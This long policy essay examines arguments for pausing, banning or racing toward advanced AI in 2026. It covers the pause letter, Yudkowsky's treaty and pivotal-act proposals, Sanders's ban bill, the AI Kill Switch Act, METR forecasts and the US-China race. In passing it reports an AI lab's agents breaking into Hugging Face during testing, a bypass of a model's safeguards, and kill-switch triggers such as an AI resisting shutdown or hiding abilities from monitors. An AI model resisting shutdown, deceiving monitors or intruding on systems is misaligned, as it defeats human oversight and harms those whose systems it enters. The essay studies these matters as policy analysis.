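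Some consequences also outlast the order that caused them. A later president can restore environmental review for new data centers, but not for those already running. If a state dropped a bill for fear of losing broadband funding, its residents will have gone without that law for as long as the threat lasted. People who believe that AI will change the world within two or three years have particular reason to doubt this defense, because their forecast implies that the most important decisions will come before the next president takes office in January 2029.

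## Do those who want AI slowed or banned argue the same way?

People who want AI slowed or stopped often share the laboratories' forecasts and argue from them just as urgently. Most want a statute or a treaty, which legislators or governments can reject. A few have proposed that whoever gains the ability to stop dangerous AI should use it without asking anyone.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

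On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000 people including Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not agree quickly.

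The signatories also wrote that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet their plan gave those leaders a large role, since the laboratories would spend the six months writing safety rules with independent experts. The letter also called for new regulators and liability laws, but only "in parallel" with that work.

The signatories also did not specify which part of a government should impose the halt. Congress rarely passes a contested bill in six months, so a quick moratorium in the United States would probably have had to come from the president, and no statute clearly gave him power over the training of AI models. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would affect few developers, which made the request more modest but did not settle who should enforce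 it. No government imposed a halt, no leading laboratory agreed to one, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, his *Time* article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large data center, the others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

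Yudkowsky was asking for states to use force under a treaty, not for private violence. Governments would negotiate the treaty in the ordinary way, and in the United States two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. But a country that refused to join would still face bombing for breaking the treaty's rules, even if its legislature had debated the treaty and rejected it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, gives the public a much larger role. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have since signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates,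 religious leaders and political figures from left and right. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

The Statement would require public agreement before anyone could build superintelligence, but not before the ban begins. The organizers could reply that the public already agrees. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that their polling found 64% in favor of such a ban and 5% in favor of the status quo. But people answering a poll react to a sentence they have just heard, before anyone has told them who would enforce the ban or what its downsides would be. The Statement also doesn't specify who would decide when public support is strong enough to lift the ban.

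### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case for drastic prevention in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (a mix of good and harm). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck more than care, and people cannot un-invent a technology once it exists.

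Bostrom's main example is a version of history in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, some people would have destroyed cities, and no police force could have caught them all beforehand.

Whether such a discovery would be fatal depends on how the world is organized. Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

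- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No global authority can reliably stop states from acting against the common interest.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world has left this condition. Bostrom considers holding back dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough, because one country or one person could defeat the effort. That leaves preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to stop states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs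 of forbidden work, and officers intervene.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could help a despot crush all opposition, and that a global tyranny would have no free country outside it to bring it down. He presents the hypothesis as a reason for stronger policing and governance, but one that other reasons might outweigh. Still, he suggests that states might need to develop the capacity in advance, because a black ball could do its damage before they had time to build it.

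This is an argument from urgency without a timeline. Trump's energy emergency could end when the country had enough power plants, but nobody could ever show that no technology capable of destroying civilization remained to be discovered. Emergency powers based on Bostrom's hypothesis would therefore never lose their justification.

### Pivotal acts

The plainest proposal for bypassing deliberation from the side of caution is the "pivotal act". In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky argues that if one careful group learns to build and control a powerful AI system, less careful groups will soon be able to build one too, and any one of them could lose control of it and kill everyone. He concludes that the careful group must use its system to do something large enough to prevent all the others from building theirs. His example is destroying the world's graphics processors, the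 chips used to train AI. He said this was not an actual plan, but he meant that the real act would have to be about that drastic.

In terms of the argument from urgency, this group would judge the danger, choose the remedy and carry it out before anyone could object, including legislatures and the owners of the chips.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had already criticized this way of thinking in a 2022 essay, "'Pivotal Act' Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments". He argued that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them, and governments, good reason to treat it as a threat. They will be less willing to share safety research with it and more eager to build powerful AI first. Trust inside the laboratory suffers too, because employees know that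 a few of their colleagues may control the most powerful tool in the world.

Critch also thought that advocates of pivotal acts were too pessimistic about everyone else, because a group that can build a system capable of such an act can also demonstrate the danger to governments, which already have the authority to restrict hardware. In a later essay he distinguished a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, a world in which nobody is likely to build catastrophic AI. Many institutions acting together could bring about that outcome without any one group seizing control.

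Unilateral action is even riskier because of a statistical problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named "the unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose ten groups could each carry out a drastic act that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The act will probably happen even if all ten groups are well-meaning and usually right, because one mistaken group is enough. Requiring several groups to agree first would remove most of this risk.

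The events of 2026 partly support Critch. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led to a bipartisan bill within two days, so clear evidence of danger did prompt legislators to act. But Congress had still passed nothing by December, and Yudkowsky could fairly argue that it would have been too late to stop a faster-moving danger. He had already changed his own proposal by then, and was asking governments for a treaty nine months after "AGI Ruin".

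### Sanders's emergency

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, followed much the same sequence as the pause letter. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains a bill he proposed in March, quotes both the letter and the 2025 Statement. According to Common Dreams, in August he told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to honor their past promises to pause, and warned that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will".

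On September 3 Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department has rules for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Sanders said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide the future of humanity.

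The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers models already on sale. That uncertainty is a serious problem in a law that carries prison sentences of up to 20 years.

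The department would also have wide discretion. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that its secretary would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and have complete access to laboratories' data centers. So Congress would vote on the ban, but one official would decide how much of the industry needed permits.

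On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". He acknowledged that experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He also said that states would shut a restaurant whose food made customers sick, while Congress let companies build something that leading experts thought might kill everyone.

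Sanders's declaration of a national emergency over AI changed no law. Only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and no vote followed the speech, as Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Trump had used that act in 2025 to speed up energy projects. Sanders used the phrase "national emergency" to ask Congress to pass a bill, and his colleagues were free to ignore him.

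Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has her own framework. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, and some rising progressives support the idea, including Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*. Sanders is also due to chair the Senate's health and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI. But Wilkins found it uncertain whether moderate Democrats would back the ban, and it would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, as Giella (2026) recalled in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

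### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has a better chance of passing because it requires much less. Companies could keep building AI but would have to be able to turn it off. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

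The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, also creates an emergency power. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security can determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The department can then order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. Covered incidents include an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage.

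The company would have to obey immediately. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The department would have to report each order to Congress, but Congress would not have to approve it, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

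The commentary *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) exaggerates when its headline warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The secretary must find that an incident has happened, and a court can review the finding. But one very loose part of the definition covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so a customer service agent that went slightly off task might qualify. The requirement that orders be proportionate would then be the main protection.

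The bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

The best argument for the Lieu–Moran bill is that officials can already do something similar with less procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and had to suspend access for everyone, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. Under the bill, an official who wanted the same result would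 have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court.

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, wants the bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends in January. One drawback is that some of the members voting would have just lost their seats, though they could still vote no. If the bill passed, legislators would have debated an emergency power before officials needed it, which is much better than improvising one during a crisis.

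### Who studies the risk, and who decides?

Some researchers who take the risk of human extinction seriously are wary of the politics that concern about it can lead to. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the academic study of existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, had developed around a "techno-utopian approach", which values humanity's survival largely for the vast, technologically advanced future it could have. Few people hold that view, yet it affected which dangers researchers studied and which remedies they thought acceptable. If protecting trillions of future lives justifies almost any sacrifice, global surveillance can start to look reasonable.

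Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to separate the study of extinction from this one ethical outlook, and to let many more people judge which risks are worth taking. They also expected wider deliberation to make decisions safer, because a small group with similar beliefs is likely to share blind spots.

Kemp had described a related danger that year in an article for BBC Future. He argued that governments have a "stomp reflex", a tendency to seize and abuse emergency powers when they feel threatened. Officials often fear that the public will panic in a disaster, but most people stay calm and help one another. Kemp was more worried about how leaders react. A warning of extinction would be about the strongest possible trigger for this reflex.

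Existential-risk researchers have several replies. Bostrom himself described the dangers of surveillance and did not conclude that governments should introduce it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord told readers who worry about extinction not to take irreversible actions unilaterally. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman later argued that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on a techno-utopian outlook, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive now already justifies far more spending on prevention than governments undertake. They also thought a democratic government should go no further than its citizens would accept.

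These replies show that the researchers don't want tyranny, but Kemp's warning was about governments. A minister could cite Bostrom to justify a surveillance program without repeating his reservations. The warning applies less to independent audits of AI companies, which give a government little it could use against its opponents, than to the power to inspect every data center and license every large model.

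### Is a pause easier to undo?

Advocates of restriction have one argument that advocates of speed lack, which is that a pause can be reversed. A country that pauses AI loses some time but can start again if the danger turns out to be small, whereas it may have no second chance if it builds superintelligence and the danger turns out to be real. Sanders's phrase "safe than sorry" summarizes this argument. It also depends less on forecasts, and some campaigners would want a pause whether superintelligence was two years away or ten.

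A pause in AI development is easier to undo than the creation of superintelligence, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because a long pause also closes off some options. During a pause, people may die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. If a less careful country keeps building, those who paused may have no say in what it creates. Avoiding extinction could still justify these losses.

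The strongest objection is that somebody must find secret training runs, inspect data centers and punish violators, and those powers may be as hard to take back as the technology. Supporters can answer that training the most capable models requires huge data centers owned by a few companies, so inspectors would not need to watch ordinary people as Bostrom's officers do. That is true at the start of a pause, but as algorithms improve, smaller data centers can do the same work, so enforcers have to watch more people the longer the pause lasts. Yudkowsky wanted a cap that kept falling because of such improvements, and the Sanders bill lets the secretary keep adjusting the definition of advanced AI for the same reason.

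The enforcers of a pause may also control how long it lasts. Under the Sanders bill, the pause ends when the new department has its rules and review process ready, so a department that delayed them, deliberately or not, would prolong its own power to enforce the pause.

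## Have the claims about timelines and the race been true?

Arguments for building AI faster usually rest on the claims that very capable AI is near and that China is close behind. The evidence for the first claim has become much stronger since 2025. The claim about China is harder to judge because it depends on what China is supposed to be racing toward.

### Sixty years of forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could do very little of it. In 2015 Elon Musk expected fully self-driving cars in about two years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

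AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August, with one success, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasts in general. The site also gives a forecast that comes true a year late the same grade as one that was wrong by decades, like Simon's.

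### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

Most people in early 2025 discounted predictions of rapid AI progress too much, though this history made some discounting reasonable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts against what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

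The biggest surprises were in mathematics. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000. Their median guess was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

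Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in finding that the optimists were right. But he uses published results and forecasts with recorded dates, and he includes his own errors in both directions. His median forecast for the leading laboratories' combined revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, now looks too high.

The boldest well-known forecast also predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, had AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. That is still very fast, given that many readers had dismissed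 the scenario as science fiction.

### What METR measures

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Its staff give AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and estimate how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they then fit a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to this estimated time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. This does not mean the system can replace the expert for two hours, since much of an expert's work is very different from a self-contained test.

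Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, and in March 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimates that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The speed of improvement is better established than the exact horizons. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.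 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI has nearly as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a half-hour one, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond half an hour. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks also favor work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.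 But METR rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI performs far worse on real work than on tests. It compares test-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for tasks that the companies' own employees gave AI. For the same models, the test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from employees assigning tasks that are impossible or badly described, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be further ahead. Even so, a long time horizon on METR's tasks is poor evidence that AI can do a researcher's job unsupervised for that long.

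### From faster research to superintelligence

If AI speeds up AI research, progress could soon become faster than any trend measured so far would predict. The best outside evidence on whether this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators interviewed staff and saw internal information including data on training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts. They estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

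Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is sensible if the findings are right, but the public has to trust METR's judgment of material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Five days later the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) asked in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be close to superintelligence.

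They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | When AI could replace the best human researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run their own simulation of AI progress and keep the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

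The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same one or two companies. If METR is wrong about the acceleration, several of the dates will be wrong too. The group's simulation had also failed an important test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied for November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this but had not settled on an explanation. The model may be missing something that would also affect future progress.

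Automating AI research is also different from reaching superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the path between them as a loop. Better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if each step is strong enough. He thinks the first step looks much stronger in light of METR's findings than he had believed. The second could still fail, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a laboratory with a million AI researchers might not have enough chips for most of them. He concludes that full automation of AI research is coming sooner than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable.

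There is good evidence that AI is improving very quickly at work that a computer can check, and reasonable evidence that it has sped up research at one company. Superintelligence by 2028 is still a forecast, though a far more plausible one than it was in 2024. Aschenbrenner's case for a secret government project depends on that forecast, but Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents does not.

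### What is left of the skeptics' case?

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It became the most influential case against expecting superintelligence soon. They considered even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal," and objected to treating AI as something like a new species. They expected its effects to unfold over decades, because after a technology is invented, companies have to build useful products with it, and people and organizations have to change how they work. They also doubted that there were many mental tasks at which AI could far outperform trained people, as it had in chess.

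That last doubt looks weaker now that AI has solved mathematical problems that defeated the best mathematicians for decades. Computers can check answers in mathematics, as in chess, so a defender could treat it as a special case. But they can also check much of programming, which is central to AI research. In July, Narayanan (2026) still thought in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. METR's report four months later suggested that this break might already have begun.

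Their claim about slow adoption has held up much better. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI's abilities, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and that most forecasters were right not to expect them by now. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in September, after a few weeks off in New England. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now take transformative AI seriously but still expect people and organizations to set the pace of social change.

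Slow adoption gives legislators years to write good rules for hiring software or medical devices. It also weakens the claim that a country with a slightly better model will quickly dominate the world economy. But it offers no protection against a model that breaks into computers, and a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

### How far behind is China?

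Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Abiri cited a gap that had narrowed from nine percent to two, but that figure came from people rating chatbots' answers. Models can be hard to tell apart in conversation and still differ a lot on long technical tasks. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a system seven months behind handles tasks about a quarter as long.

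These comparisons use models that the public can test. The leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released, and outsiders know even less about what Chinese companies are holding back. The claim that China is close behind is therefore roughly true for released models and uncertain for unreleased ones.

A follower's lag also depends on what the leader does. Copying a method takes less work than discovering it, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that automates research, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, better security would do more for America's lead than building that AI sooner, and Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat if the American companies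 they learn from did.

American chip controls, which began in October 2022, were supposed to keep the gap between American and Chinese AI wide. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. At the same event Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, said the gap might be growing.

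Those who warn that China is about to win have been inconsistent about chips. On December 8, 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than anything Nvidia could legally sell there before. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race for supremacy. Defenders of the sale argue that it keeps China dependent on American technology. But Chinese companies say they lack this kind of hardware, and it is strange to treat selling it to them as less of a threat to the American lead than a state's rules on lending software.

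### What is China trying to build?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans had embraced the story of a race to superintelligence with little evidence that China was in one. China's policies largely support his argument. Its 2017 national plan set the competitive goal of making the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, but it concentrated on industry and research in general. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of 70% of users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would probably not make adoption its main target.

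The best reply is that Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence while promising tens of billions of dollars for computing. The American push also came from companies, years before the US government took much interest. The Chinese leadership has also addressed the subject. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to what can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI", and American analysts have disagreed about which it meant.

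Another reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. China's government can redirect companies and power supplies quickly, and might do so in secret. Most of the evidence about its aims comes from before the AI advances of late 2026, which may have persuaded officials in Beijing as they persuaded many forecasters elsewhere. This is a good reason to watch China closely and seek agreements that both sides can verify, but a weaker reason to assume that a secret project already exists, since that would treat a lack of evidence as proof.

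Public information suggests that China is a strong commercial competitor and that a few of its companies want to build superintelligence, but that the country has too few chips. This fits the first of the two races Mark Beall described to Congress much better than the second.

### How declaring a race can start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about this language for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with the philosopher Stephen Cave, argues that talk of a race is harmful even if no race follows, because countries need careful discussion and cooperation to use AI well, and an atmosphere of insecurity discourages both. A real race would also give developers an incentive to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Even a clear victory would be dangerous, because it could leave the winner with too much power.

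A simple game shows how talk can lead to a race. Suppose the United States and China can each hold back or race. The table gives each country's score for each outcome, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, because winning alone with a technology that might escape control is worse than developing it carefully together. But the worst result for either country is to hold back while the other races, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

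If American officials think there is an 80% chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to them on average, while racing is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so they should hold back. Suppose a series of speeches about Chinese ambitions then lowers their estimate to 50%. Holding back is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they should race, as they should whenever their estimate is below two-thirds. Chinese officials who hear the same speeches can make the same calculation about the Americans, and each side's preparations will then confirm the other's fears. This can happen even if neither side wanted a race at the start, and a mistaken belief can drive it just as a true one can, as happened with American fears of a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s.

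Something like this may have happened with chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that in certain technologies America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The United States introduced the chip controls three weeks later. China was already trying to make its own chips, but now it had much more reason to hurry and to assume the United States meant to hold it back permanently.

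An advocate of racing can object that the table undervalues winning alone. If winning alone were worth 5, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, yet both would end up worse off than if neither had raced. In this prisoner's dilemma, friendlier speeches would not help, and only an agreement that each side could verify would change the result. Which table is right depends on whether the winner could control superintelligence and keep it from being stolen. Lifland and colleagues doubt both, and if they are right, winning alone is worth much less than 5. Claims that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world make officials more likely to accept the second table, whether or not the claims are true.

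### How much is an interested speaker's word worth?

Most people who make these claims gain something if others believe them. A confident announcement can be weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. To use invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within two years, and then the head of a laboratory tells investors that it will. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate only to about 33%. Suppose instead that he made a statement that hurts his company, and that he would do so 60% of the time if AGI were near and 10% of the time if it weren't. That should raise your estimate from 30% to 72%.

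Some of OpenAI's progress reports are better evidence than others. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern" that month, and was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI chose the target, defined the term and did the measuring, so the announcement alone is weak evidence. Its November finding that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tests is more persuasive, because it makes the product look less impressive. That finding still needs some care, since a company facing calls for regulation may want to appear further from superintelligence.

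The same test applies to claims about the race. An American company that asks for fewer rules has reason to call China's progress alarming whether or not it is alarmed. Lin and Tang had more to lose by telling Chinese investors and officials that their companies were unlikely to catch up, although both would benefit if saying so helped them get more chips.

By Todd's scoring, though, the company leaders were closer to the truth in 2025 than the disinterested superforecasters, and people who ignored the leaders because of their motives would have forecast badly. This is partly because the leaders could see unreleased models. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the leaders' optimism came from those models and how much from the need to raise money.

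Outside measurement is the best remedy. METR's acceleration estimate is more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and he wants members to see the full report. They could read it in a closed session, which would keep the details from competitors and let people outside the industry judge the evidence.

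## What happened when nuclear weapons were developed under claims of urgency?

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are invoking a secret program that American scientists urged their government to pursue because they thought Germany was ahead. Over the next two decades, American officials made three more major decisions about nuclear weapons under similar pressure. Most of the documents are now public, so historians can compare what those officials feared with what the enemy was doing.

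### The race against Germany

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a bomb, and he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reprints the letter, dated August 2, 1939. Einstein asked the government to secure a supply of uranium ore, appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money, according to the Library of Congress (2020). *Are you really in a race?* describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, which is much more than Einstein requested. He also warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The letter did not reach Roosevelt until October, and he did not approve a large program for another two years.

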